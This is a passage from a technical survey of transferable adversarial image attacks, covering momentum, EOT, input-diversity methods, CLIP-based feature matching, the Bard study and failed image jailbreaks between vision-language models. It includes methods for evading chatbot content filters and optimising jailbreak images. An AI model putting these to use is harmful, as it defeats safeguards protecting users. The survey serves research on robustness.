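All the methods ran for the same number of steps, but the one in the last row used eleven times as many gradients as the others, so some of its advantage may come from averaging over more points. The gain from Nesterov's look-ahead disappeared on harder targets. When Wang and colleagues optimised perturbations on four ordinary classifiers and tested them on three adversarially trained ones, standard and Nesterov momentum both averaged 33.0 per cent, while enhanced momentum reached 58.0.

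Small differences in success rate between papers mean little here. Dong and colleagues report 48.8 per cent and Wang and colleagues 44.5 per cent for the same attack, surrogate, unseen model and perturbation budget, using different samples of 1,000 images.

In *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025), Lei, Guo and colleagues list standard and Nesterov momentum as the traditional approach. They object that such methods improve the optimiser, while success still depends heavily on the surrogate. Momentum is still used, and attacks on vision-language models have their own variant, Patch Momentum.

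## 2017 to 2022: averaging over image transformations

Slightly rotating or rescaling an early adversarial image was often enough to restore the correct label, and some researchers concluded that real-world attacks on cameras were not feasible.

This is partly because the sign update sets each pixel value separately, so the perturbation can vary sharply from one pixel to the next. If neighbouring values alternate between +16 and −16 levels, shifting the image by half a pixel replaces each value with the average of two neighbours, which cancels the perturbation but leaves the photograph looking almost the same. Rotation and rescaling average neighbouring pixels in a similar way.

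### The EOT objective

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, included the transformations in the optimisation. With expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker chooses a distribution of random transformations φ and solves

minimise E[ L(φ(x + δ), y) ] over δ, subject to E[ d(φ(x + δ), φ(x)) ] < ε

Here y is the target label, d is a distance between images, and E is the average over random draws of φ. This constraint limits the average difference between the transformed images, which are what the classifier receives, whereas the usual budget limits the change to the image file. The distinction matters for solid objects, where x may be a flat texture wrapped around a 3D model and only the rendered views need to look alike.

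In their experiments, Athalye and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty of λ times the distance, measured in LAB, a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equal to people. Their perturbations therefore have no fixed cap per pixel, so their success rates are not comparable with those of attacks that cap each pixel's change at 16/255.

Nobody can compute the average over all transformations exactly, so the optimiser draws K of them at each step and averages the gradients:

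∇ₓ E[L] ≈ (1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓ L(φₖ(x + δ), y)

By the chain rule, each gradient passes back through φₖ to the original pixels, so φₖ must have a usable derivative. Rotations, crops and rescaling have one because every output pixel is a weighted sum of input pixels. A simple 3D rendering also has the form Mx + b for a fixed pose and lighting, with M and b recomputed for each new pose.

### Images, renderings and printed objects

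Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on Inception v3 with randomly chosen target classes. For flat images, they combined rotation by up to 22.5 degrees either way, rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, shifts, noise and small brightness changes. They also rendered 3D models of ten objects, including a sofa and a taxi, from random viewpoints, with 20 target classes for each. They had a turtle and a baseball printed in colour and photographed each 100 times while walking around it.

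| Test | Views of each item | Target class | True class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images | 1,000 | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 rendered objects | 100 | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle (target: rifle) | 100 | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball (target: espresso) | 100 | 59% | 10% |

Without a perturbation, the classifier recognised about 70 per cent of the transformed images and renderings, and all the photographs of the printed objects. Results for the rendered objects varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. When the classifier did not label the turtle a rifle, it most often chose "revolver", followed by "holster".

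The printer reproduced colours badly, so Athalye and colleagues added random colour errors to the transformations, along with camera noise and lighting that ranged from half to double its original level. This model of printing and photography was crude, and they tested only two objects, but the perturbations carried over from simulation to real photographs.

Robustness to more transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. Rotation alone requires a smaller perturbation than rotation combined with shifts and rescaling. No perturbation remains effective if the transformation is extreme enough, such as one that replaces every pixel with a random value.

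### Surviving processing and transferring to another model

Athalye and colleagues computed and tested every EOT perturbation on the same classifier. Their results therefore support the claim that the perturbation survives processing, meaning that the surrogate still errs on φ(x + δ), but not the claim that it transfers, meaning that a different model errs on x + δ.

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues used EOT to optimise speed-limit signs against a classifier they had trained. They printed the signs and fooled the commercial sign-recognition system of a real car. The perturbation had to survive printing and filming and also transfer to an unknown model, so we cannot tell from this result alone how much EOT contributed to either.

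A perturbation that survives image transformations can also transfer to other models, because a transformation followed by a model is itself a model. If a transformation φ leaves the loss roughly unchanged, then f′(x) = f(φ(x)) is another working classifier, available without any additional training. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) call this model augmentation in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*. Attacking many transformed views then resembles attacking an ensemble. But if the loss were exactly unchanged for every possible image, the gradients would be unchanged too, and the extra view would add nothing.

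Views are a weaker substitute for separate networks, however, because they all share one set of weights. The earlier example split each network's gradient into a common part and an individual part. With views, the individual part splits again, which gives three unrelated parts:

- c, which other models share;
- w, which comes from this network's weights and appears in every view;
- v, which changes from view to view.

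As an invented example, let their squared lengths be 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5, so the whole gradient has length one and a cosine of 0.05 with the gradient of another such model. Averaging over many views removes v but raises the cosine to about 0.07 at most, because w remains. Averaging over many different networks as well would remove w and raise the cosine to about 0.22. A perturbation can therefore survive every rotation in the sampled set and still depend on a quirk of one network.

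They also show that averaging gives no benefit when v is already small, because there is little to remove and the transformations still pull the gradient away from the one for the untransformed image. At a fixed perturbation budget, a perturbation that has to work on many views may also be weaker on each of them.

In practice the two claims overlap, because most systems resize an image before passing it to their network. Some perturbations may therefore fail to transfer because the other system's resizing disrupts them.

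### Random resizing at every step

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, used random transformations specifically for transfer. Their diverse-input attack changes one term of the iterated update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(φₜ(xₜ), y)) )

At each step, with probability p, φₜ enlarges the 299-pixel image to a random size below 330 pixels and pads it with zeros at random positions to 330; otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. Xie and colleagues also tried rotation and flipping, but resizing with padding transferred best. They distinguish their method from EOT because it uses one random transformation per step instead of averaging over several. The gradient from that one transformation is still an unbiased, though noisy, estimate of EOT's average gradient.

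The experiments used 5,000 ImageNet images, a perturbation budget of 15 levels and p = 0.5. The table gives untargeted success rates, averaged over four ordinary surrogates. Attacks with momentum use the MI-FGSM update.

| Attack | Unseen ordinary classifiers | Unseen adversarially trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated | 15.6% | 3.3% |
| With random resizing | 36.9% | 6.6% |
| With momentum | 41.4% | 10.7% |
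| With both | 65.3% | 18.5% |

On ordinary classifiers, resizing alone added about 21 percentage points, momentum alone about 26, and the two together about 50. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that resizing and momentum mostly correct different faults.

Whether resizing or momentum worked better against adversarially trained classifiers depended on the surrogates. When Xie and colleagues attacked six networks together and tested on a seventh, adversarially trained one, the average success rate was 34 per cent with resizing alone, 22 with momentum alone, 43 with both and 12 with neither.

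### When resizing lowers transfer

Random resizing became a default part of transfer attacks. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, tested whether it helps with every surrogate. They ran a momentum attack at 16/255 with and without resizing against four unseen ImageNet classifiers of different designs. Resizing raised the average error rate from 44.0 to 58.6 per cent when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0 to 65.7 per cent when the surrogate was adversarially trained.

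Jiang and Chen found that resizing displaced the gradients by a similar amount on ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates, but reduced their variance only on the ordinary one, where they were noisy to begin with. In the decomposition above, v is already small for an adversarially trained surrogate. They offer this only as a possible explanation, and the pattern has limits, since the effect was within 1.5 points of zero on CIFAR-100, a set of small images.

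The choice of surrogate mattered more than the resizing. Even with resizing, the adversarially trained surrogate transferred better than the ordinary one.

### Averaging over shifts with a single gradient

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, took a weighted average over shifted copies of the image:

maximise Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · L(φᵢⱼ(x + δ), y)

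where φᵢⱼ shifts the image by i pixels in one direction and j in the other. With shifts of up to seven pixels either way, each step would need 15 × 15 = 225 gradients. Dong and colleagues reduced this to one. The gradient for a shifted copy, expressed in the original pixels, is the gradient at the shifted image moved back by the same amount. If the gradient at the shifted image is nearly the same array of numbers as the gradient at the original, the sum consists of displaced copies of one gradient. Adding displaced copies with fixed weights is a convolution, so the update becomes

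xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓ L(xₜ, y))

where W is a grid of weights that sum to 1 and are usually largest in the middle. In effect, W blurs the gradient. Take three neighbouring values with gradients +0.4, −0.1 and +0.3, and weights of ¼, ½ and ¼. The middle value becomes 0.1 − 0.05 + 0.075 = +0.125, so that pixel now moves in the same direction as its neighbours, and the perturbation becomes smoother.

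Dong and colleagues tested eight defended classifiers. Three were adversarially trained, and the others mostly processed the image before classifying it. The average success rates over four surrogates, at a budget of 16 levels, were:

| Attack | Without blurring | With blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 13.7% | 28.1% |
| With momentum | 19.6% | 36.6% |
| With random resizing | 28.6% | 49.4% |

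On undefended classifiers, the gain was smaller and uneven. Adding the blur to a momentum attack raised the average success rate from 52 to 58 per cent. Success rose by about 11 points on two older networks, VGG-16 and the first version of ResNet-152, and by about 2 points on the others.

The results are solid, but the derivation is weaker. Dong and colleagues checked that a classifier's loss changes little when the image shifts, which doesn't show that the gradient array stays in place. If the loss were exactly unchanged by shifts for every image, the gradient would move with the image, and moving it back would return the original gradient with no blur. So the benefit may come from the smoothness of the perturbation and have little to do with averaging over shifts.

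### Averaging over darker copies

Lin and colleagues used the average

(1/m) · Σᵢ L(x/2ⁱ, y), for i = 0 to m − 1

They call the method scale-invariant, but it divides the pixel values, so the copies are darker, not smaller. They found that the average loss of four classifiers stays nearly constant when the pixel values are multiplied by anything from 0.1 to 1.3. They set m = 5, so each step needs five gradients, and the darkest copy is multiplied by 1/16, or about 0.06, which is just below that range.

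They report the darker copies only in combination with Nesterov momentum, so the effect of the copies alone is unknown. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the average success rates were:

| Attack | Unseen ordinary classifiers | Unseen adversarially trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated | 18.2% | 4.1% |
| With Nesterov momentum | 48.3% | 10.7% |
| With Nesterov momentum and darker copies | 72.3% | 26.3% |

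The gain from the copies therefore required five times the computation. Lin and colleagues combined darker copies, Nesterov momentum, resizing and blurring in an attack on an ensemble of four ordinary classifiers. The resulting perturbations fooled three adversarially trained classifiers on 93.5 per cent of images, compared with about 80 per cent for resizing and blurring alone.

### One view per step or many

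Drawing K views per step requires computing K gradients. If the draws are independent, the standard deviation of the average gradient falls by a factor of √K, so four times the computation halves the noise. With the sign update, this noise can flip the sign of a gradient component and so reverse a full-sized step in that component.

Suppose the gradient of one pixel value averages +0.2 over all views, with a standard deviation of 0.6 and a bell-shaped distribution:

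| Views per step | Standard deviation of the average | Steps in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 25% |
| 16 | 0.15 | 9% |

Momentum can do some of this averaging over time. With μ = 1 and one view per step, the running total after ten steps includes gradients from ten views. If the average gradient had stayed at +0.2, the chance of a wrong direction at the tenth step would be about 15 per cent. This would require ten gradient computations in total, compared with 160 for sixteen views per step. However, the first steps are as noisy as they are without momentum, and the older gradients were computed on earlier versions of the image.

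Taking many small steps has a similar effect to momentum, because steps in wrong directions partly cancel. This may be why Xie and colleagues found that momentum's advantage shrank as they increased the number of steps from 15 to 31.

The optimiser can also draw the transformations once and reuse them, or draw new ones at every step. Morgulis and colleagues switched from a fixed set to fresh draws, and found that 32 per step gave results similar to 256. With 32 draws per step over 3,000 steps, a perturbation is optimised over 96,000 transformations. For their 3D renderings, Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 views but reused up to 32 from the previous step, because computing new poses took a lot of computation.

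All this assumes independent draws. Overlapping crops of one photograph share pixels, so their gradients can be correlated, in which case averaging reduces their variance more slowly. Later work on vision-language models derives a variance bound for averaged crops.

### Gradients through JPEG compression

Most websites compress uploaded photographs, so compression is an obvious transformation to include. JPEG separates brightness from colour, divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and converts each block into 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of one pattern, from coarse to fine. It divides every coefficient by a number q from a table, rounds the result to a whole number and stores it. The decoder multiplies each stored number by its q and reverses the other steps.

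All of these operations except rounding are easy to differentiate. A rounded value stays constant until it jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and no gradient passes back to the pixels. Wiyatno and colleagues use the term "shattered gradients" for gradients that are hard to compute because of operations like rounding.

The usual remedy is a straight-through gradient. The forward pass uses real rounding, so the loss is correct for the compressed image. The backward pass treats rounding as if it had changed nothing and uses a derivative of 1. In code, this takes one line:

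r(u) = u + stop( round(u) − u )

where "stop" tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant when it computes derivatives.

With q = 10, a coefficient of 23 becomes 2.3, which rounds to 2 and decodes to 20. A coefficient of 24 also decodes to 20, but 26 decodes to 30. The true derivative at 23 is zero, while the straight-through value of 1 matches the average slope over a longer distance.

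For fine patterns, q is usually large and the approximation is worse. When q = 60, any coefficient smaller than 30 in magnitude decodes to zero, so raising one from 8 to 18 has no effect after compression. The straight-through gradient still has a slope of 1 there, so the optimiser can use part of the perturbation budget on detail that compression removes. A smoother substitute for rounding, round(u) + (u − round(u))³, has a slope close to zero when u is near a whole number. This avoids some of these ineffective changes but also gives the optimiser little signal for some useful ones.

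The JPEG quality setting changes the table of q values. An attacker who doesn't know the setting can draw a new one at each step, as with rotations and crops.

### Processing outside the sampled set

Athalye and colleagues state that EOT does not guarantee robustness to transformations outside the chosen distribution. Robustness often seems to extend somewhat beyond it, but unevenly. Xie and colleagues used an ensemble of eight surrogates to attack the top three defences from the 2017 competition. One of these defences applied random resizing and padding, the same kind of transformation their attack used.

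| Processing in the defence | Momentum | Momentum and random resizing | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 45.7% | 69.8% | 24.1 |
| JPEG, rotation, shifting and zooming | 46.6% | 64.4% | 17.8 |
| Denoising network | 14.9% | 20.0% | 5.1 |

The gain was largest for the matching transformation and smallest for the denoiser, an early form of purification that uses a network trained to remove perturbations. Each defence also had its own classifier, so the processing may not explain all of the difference in gain.

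Dong and colleagues' method of blurring gradients had a similar gap for JPEG compression. It raised the momentum attack's success rate by 16 to 21 percentage points against the other seven defences, but by only about 9 against JPEG.

Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues (2023) write in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* that most uses of EOT for physical attacks sample only image filters and two-dimensional changes such as rotation and shear. These can't reproduce the perspective of a printed patch filmed from the side. They instead rendered the patch on 3D objects, with a virtual camera in random positions, and report that this was 11 per cent more effective against systems with several cameras. They also note that a patch's robustness depends on the combination of transformations, and that no algorithm exists for finding the best combination for a given situation.

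## 2021 to 2024: CLIP as the surrogate, and perturbations that did not transfer

An ImageNet classifier is an awkward surrogate for a model that answers in free text, because its loss covers only 1,000 labels and none of them describes a scene such as a man riding a horse on a beach. CLIP has no fixed list of labels, so an attacker can use any sentence or picture as the target of a perturbation. CLIP's training pairs also cover far more subjects than ImageNet's classes do.

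Developers also reuse CLIP inside other systems, where it reads images for language models, supplies content to picture generators and filters uploads. A perturbation that displaces the CLIP vector may therefore affect many of these systems at once. CLIP remains a common surrogate even where this no longer holds. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) uses one of its larger encoders, ViT-L/14, for all encoder-based attacks, although several of the tested models have encoders of their own. (ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of square patches.)

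### Three feature-matching objectives

Let f be CLIP's image encoder and g its text encoder, with all outputs scaled to length one. Within the budget ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, an attacker can

- push the image's vector away from its original position: maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²
- pull it towards a target caption c: maximise f(x + δ) · g(c)
- pull it towards a target image x*: maximise f(x + δ) · f(x*)

With an ensemble, the attacker adds up the same term over several encoders.

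For vectors of length one, the squared distance in the first objective equals 2 − 2s, where s is the cosine similarity, so the attacker minimises the similarity to the original. The gradient is 2Jᵀ(f(x + δ) − f(x)), where J holds the derivatives of the vector with respect to the pixels. This gradient is exactly zero at δ = 0, so a run that starts from the unaltered image never changes it. The attacker has to start from random noise, or transform the image at random before encoding it.

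The two pulling objectives look interchangeable, because CLIP's training brings matching images and captions together. But matching pairs are close only by comparison with mismatched ones. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, took 50,000 ImageNet photographs, gave each a random caption from another dataset as its target, and had Stable Diffusion generate a target image from that caption. With ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP encoder, the average similarities to the caption were:

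| Image | Similarity to the target caption |
|---|---|
| Unrelated photograph | 0.142 |
| Image generated from the caption | 0.313 |
| Photograph after image matching | 0.302 |
| Photograph after caption matching | 0.570 |

Even a picture made from the caption has a similarity to it of only about 0.31. Caption matching raises the similarity to 0.57, which probably puts the image's vector in a region where no ordinary picture's vector lies. Image matching ends near the value for a real example of the target. Receiving models are trained on vectors of ordinary pictures, so they should interpret the result of image matching more reliably.

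### AttackVLM

Zhao and colleagues tested both pulling objectives on six vision-language models, in an attack known as AttackVLM. They used a budget of 8/255 and 100 PGD steps of one level each, starting from δ = 0, with neither momentum nor random transformations. Their surrogates were public encoders such as CLIP's and that of BLIP, an image-captioning model. They asked the tested models what the image contained, and five CLIP text encoders scored how similar each answer was to the target caption. The average scores were:

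| Tested model | Unaltered image | Caption matching | Image matching | Image matching, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

(The paper prints identical caption-matching scores for BLIP and BLIP-2 under all five text encoders, so at least one of the two rows is probably wrong.)

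Unaltered photographs score around 0.4 because any two picture descriptions have something in common, so only the rise above that level counts as an effect of the perturbation. Image matching beat caption matching on every model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that caption matching overfits the surrogate's image-text similarity, which is consistent with the overshoot to 0.57.

Image matching raised the score by about 0.30 for BLIP and UniDiffuser, about 0.10 for BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, and 0.01 to 0.02 for Img2Prompt and LLaVA, where the perturbation had almost no effect. The final column adds a query attack, which estimates gradients by sending the tested model 100 noisy copies of the image at each of eight steps and comparing the answers with the target. On LLaVA and Img2Prompt, nearly all of the gain came from these queries. Zhao and colleagues credit transfer alone with a high success rate,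 but their scores support that for only two of the six models. The scores are also average similarities, so they don't show how many answers described the target.

LLaVA's result is surprising because its image encoder is a CLIP model. One possible explanation is that CLIP comes in several versions with separately trained weights, and a perturbation made for one version may not work on another. Another is that CLIP's similarity score depends on a single summary vector, while LLaVA uses the grid of patch vectors, so an attack could change the summary vector a lot but leave much of the grid unchanged.

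Model size may also affect transfer. *Chain of Attack* (2024) tested models of different sizes and found the larger ones more resistant, especially to targeted perturbations. It was much easier to make the models give unrelated answers. But models of different sizes also differ in their encoder, connector and training data. In the AttackVLM results, MiniGPT-4, with 14.1 billion parameters, responded far more to image matching than the smaller Img2Prompt, with 1.7 billion.

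Zhao and colleagues also examined single examples. When they gave a captioning model only the perturbation, the caption contained no trace of the target. In some failures on LLaVA, the answer mixed the original content with the target, and more optimisation steps within the same budget helped. Plain iterated attacks on classifiers show the opposite trend, but a few examples can't establish that more steps help here.

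Random noise weakened the perturbations. A model described one perturbed image of sunflowers as a red and black bird on a tree branch. After Zhao and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.025, the model described the same bird on a sunflower, and with more noise it described only sunflowers. They also saved their images as PNG files to avoid losses from compression. Averaging the objective over noise and compression would address both weaknesses directly, but AttackVLM doesn't do this.

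### The Bard study

Commercial systems that accepted images in 2023 were a stricter test because outsiders didn't know their encoders. In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) perturbed 100 images from the 2017 competition dataset and asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, to describe them. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice AttackVLM's.

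They compared an attack on encoders with an attack on whole models. The encoder attack used the push-away objective on three image encoders: CLIP, the encoder of BLIP-2, and ViT-B/16, an ordinary vision transformer. The whole-model attack raised the probability of a chosen wrong sentence,

maximise Σᵢ Σₜ log pᵢ(yₜ | x + δ, prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the t-th word of the sentence and i runs over three open vision-language models. Dong and colleagues chose a target sentence because an image has many correct descriptions, and making one of them unlikely would leave the others available.

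Both attacks ran for 500 steps. Their method randomly transforms the image's frequency content, much as earlier methods resized or shifted images. It also searches for perturbations near which every surrogate's loss is flat and the surrogates' best solutions lie close together. Unlike AttackVLM, this study used both random transformations and an ensemble designed for transfer.

A trial counted as a success only if Bard got the main object wrong. Errors in number, colour or background didn't count.

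| Images | Main object wrong | Rejected by Bard |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% | 1% |
| Perturbed on three encoders | 22% | 5% |
| Perturbed on three whole models | 10% | 1% |

In one successful attack, Bard described a panda's face as a woman's. The successful images also misled Bard when Dong and colleagues worded the question differently. With 100 images, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 22 per cent success rate is about 15 to 31 per cent.

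Dong and colleagues suggest that the encoder attack did better because image encoders resemble one another more than language models do, and because Bard's language model was probably much larger than the open ones. This is plausible, but the two attacks differed in other ways that could also explain the result. The whole-model attack had to produce a particular sentence, while the encoder attack only had to destroy the original description, and the scoring counted any wrong object as a success. The ensembles also differed in variety, since the three whole models, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, all build on the same encoder, EVA-CLIP, and so had essentially one way of encoding images.

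Dong and colleagues repeated the encoder attack on 20 images to measure what the ensemble contributed. Attacks using one encoder succeeded on zero or one image, those using two encoders on two or three, and the attack using all three on four. The trend agrees with the results for classifiers, although each step rests on one or two images.

Dong and colleagues then gave the 100 images from the encoder attack to other chatbots. GPT-4V got the main object wrong in 45 per cent of them, Bing Chat in 26 per cent and Baidu's ERNIE Bot in 86 per cent, compared with 0, 2 and 4 per cent for the unaltered images. Bing Chat also rejected 30 per cent of the perturbed images because it detected noise in them, and got about 37 per cent of the rest wrong. GPT-4V rejected none, and they attribute its higher error rate partly to vague descriptions. The gap between the systems therefore partly reflects how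 each one handles images that look damaged.

The same push-away objective got 36 of 100 violent or sexual pictures past Bard's filter for such content. Dong and colleagues had noticed that some public filters consist of an encoder like CLIP with a single trained layer on top, but they did not know whether Bard's filter worked this way.

### Tested models that contained the surrogate's encoder

The open models differ in how closely they are related to a CLIP surrogate. *Grounding-Driven Attack* lists the encoders of its tested models, which range from identical to unrelated or unknown:

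| Tested model | Image encoder | Relation to a CLIP ViT-L/14 surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | The same encoder |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | Trained separately by a similar method |
| Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3, Kimi-VL | Their own vision transformers | Different networks |
| GPT and Gemini models | Not disclosed | Unknown |

A CLIP surrogate gives white-box access to the image encoder of the models in the first row, so results on those models don't test whether a different encoder makes the same error.

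*Robust CLIP* (2024) tested perturbations computed on OpenFlamingo against LLaVA, and the reverse, with a budget of only 4/255. The two models share an encoder but have different language models and connectors. The perturbations transferred well and badly damaged the captions. The transfer attack failed when the tested model used a CLIP encoder that the researchers had retrained to resist perturbations. Both results suggest that the perturbations worked through the shared encoder.

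The same caveat applies to AttackVLM's best scores. BLIP was both a surrogate and a tested model, and UniDiffuser takes a CLIP image vector as one of its inputs. *Chain of Attack* later reached 0.752 on UniDiffuser with a transfer attack, slightly above the 0.743 that Zhao and colleagues obtained with the help of queries. Gains on that model mostly come from better ways to exploit a known encoder. The results for Bard and GPT-4V are better evidence of transfer because no one outside the companies could deliberately choose a matching surrogate, although those systems may use an encoder related to CLIP.

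Broad training doesn't guarantee a good surrogate either. A 2023 paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, reported that perturbations computed on CLIP transferred less well than those computed on DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels or captions, or on transformers trained with ordinary class labels. CLIP may therefore be useful more because the tested systems contain it than because its gradients transfer well in general.

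### Images that worked on one model only

The most extensive negative result concerns jailbreaks, inputs that make a model comply with requests it should refuse. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) expected image jailbreaks to transfer well because perturbations transfer between classifiers and earlier work had found text strings that jailbroke several language models at once, including commercial ones.

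They didn't use feature matching. They optimised one image x to make a whole model likely to give a compliant response rₙ to each of many requests qₙ:

minimise − Σₘ Σₙ log pₘ(rₙ | qₙ, x)

where m runs over the attacked models. They worked with more than 40 open vision-language models, including 18 that they built for the purpose. Most came from Prismatic, a family designed for comparisons, in which the models differ in their image encoder, language model or training data and otherwise match. Another language model, Claude 3 Opus, judged how far the answers complied.

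They attacked 30 models one at a time, using different starting images and sets of requests. Every attack succeeded within 500 gradient steps on the model it was optimised against, including on requests not used in the optimisation, but none transferred to any other model. This was true even when the other model shared an image encoder or a language model with the attacked one, and regardless of safety training.

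Ensembles didn't improve transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images on three different groups of eight models, and each image worked on all eight models in its group but on none outside it. The optimisation took about as many steps as for a single model and reached the same loss. Larger ensembles of classifiers had excluded many solutions that were peculiar to one network, but these ensembles of eight seem to have excluded almost none.

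They then looked for conditions under which transfer might be easier, and built models that were nearly copies of each other:

| Difference between the attacked and the tested model | Transfer |
|---|---|
| Extra training data for the tested model | Partial: compliance score rose from about 15% to 40–60% |
| Further passes through the same training data | Partial, and fading with each pass |
| Separate training stage for the connector | None |

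The score on the attacked model was about 87.5 per cent. In the comparison of training passes, the image was computed on a model trained for one pass over its data. After three passes, the same model scored about 40 per cent, not far above its normal level of about 30. In the first two rows, the models started from identical weights, including the connector's random initial values.

Transfer became strong only when Schaeffer and colleagues attacked eight of these near-copies together and tested the result on the remaining one, where the score came close to its maximum. Even then, the model with the separate connector stage resisted the attack. This success is of little practical help to an outsider attacking a commercial system, who has no access to near-copies of it.

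Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. They lacked the computing power for more sophisticated optimisation, which they write might have changed their findings. The study is therefore strong evidence about one simple optimisation objective, but much weaker evidence about image attacks in general.

### Too much freedom, or a private language

Schaeffer and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that an image attack has far more possible solutions than a text attack. A text jailbreak of 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of up to 160,000, allows roughly 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. An image of 512 × 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, each from 0 to 255, allows about 10 to the power of two million, so the optimiser can easily find one that exploits the quirks of all eight attacked models.

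However, freedom alone can't be the cause. A perturbation budget of 16/255 still allows up to 33 options per colour value, or about 10^1,200,000 possible images of that size. Untargeted attacks on classifiers have comparable freedom and do transfer. The difficulty seems to come from combining this freedom with a demanding goal, since a jailbreak image has to push a language model towards particular sequences of words.

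Their other explanation concerns the connector, because its separate training stage was the one change that blocked transfer completely among near-copies.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, developed this idea into a general hypothesis. They distinguished attacks on the data that models receive from attacks on the vectors inside a model. Networks trained on similar data learn similar input-output behaviour, so a change to the data should affect them similarly. But each network has its own internal coordinates, so a change to the vectors inside one network may be meaningless in another.

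They prove this for a simple case. Suppose a network computes F(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal vector and w is a fixed set of weights. A twin network has the internal vector Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every x, and any change to x has the same effect on both outputs. But if an attacker adds a vector d directly to the internal vector, the output changes by w · d in the original network and by w · Qd in the twin.

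Suppose Q is a random rotation, possibly with a reflection, and d is the strongest attack of a given length on the original network. The effect of d on the twin, divided by its effect on the original, is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. This cosine is negative half the time, and the attack then helps the twin instead of harming it. The cosine's average absolute value is about √(2/(πH)), where H is the number of entries in the internal vector, or about 2.5 per cent when H = 1,024.

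Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so they tested the idea on several kinds:

- They trained ten small image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Perturbations of the pixels transferred. Perturbations added to the output of inner layers fooled the attacked network but mostly failed on the others, with occasional success at the first layer.
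- They optimised 80 vectors to place before a language model's input. These jailbroke the attacked model but rarely any independently trained one. They did transfer between 13 versions of one model, Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, that differed only in later fine-tuning.
- They optimised text on pairs of Prismatic models and tested it on 14 others. Success ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, whereas images had shown almost no transfer within the same family.

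The internal vectors for the same input had average cosine similarities above 0.9 among the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 among independent models. Gupta and colleagues also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange a set of inputs. Some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99 on it. Such high scores can occur because the usual form of CKA ignores rotations. The network and its rotated twin in the proof would score 1, yet attacks on their internal vectors would not transfer, so cosine similarity is more informative for this purpose.

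Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the real data for a vision-language model, and that an image acts like a direct change to the model's internal vectors. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition, because the attacker changes pixels, which every model receives in the same form. According to the proof, models that behave the same on all images would fail on the same pixels. Since the models don't fail on the same pixels, they must behave differently on unusual images, even if they agree on ordinary ones.

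In their measurements, no two models represented the same images similarly after the connector, but models with the same language model became similar again in the final layer. Gupta and colleagues optimised the vectors just after the connector, using only the language model, and the resulting jailbreaks transferred. This is the best evidence that the connector stops the images from transferring, although it covers only models with a separate encoder and connector.

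### Does feature matching avoid the problem?

A feature-matching attack doesn't use a connector, so it might avoid the failure. As an invented example, suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and a connector computes w₁z₁ + w₂z₂. In ordinary photographs, z₁ varies and z₂ stays at zero. Training changes each weight in proportion to its input, so it adjusts w₁ but leaves w₂ at its random starting value. Two developers might end up with the weights (2, 0.9) and (2, −0.4).

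| Encoder output | Connector A | Connector B |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph (1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| After an attack through connector A (1, 1) | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| After matching another photograph (0.2, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both connectors handle ordinary photographs the same way. An attacker who optimises through connector A to raise its output can use z₂, which raises A's output but lowers B's. Image matching instead moves the vector to where another photograph's vector lies, so both connectors process it as that photograph.

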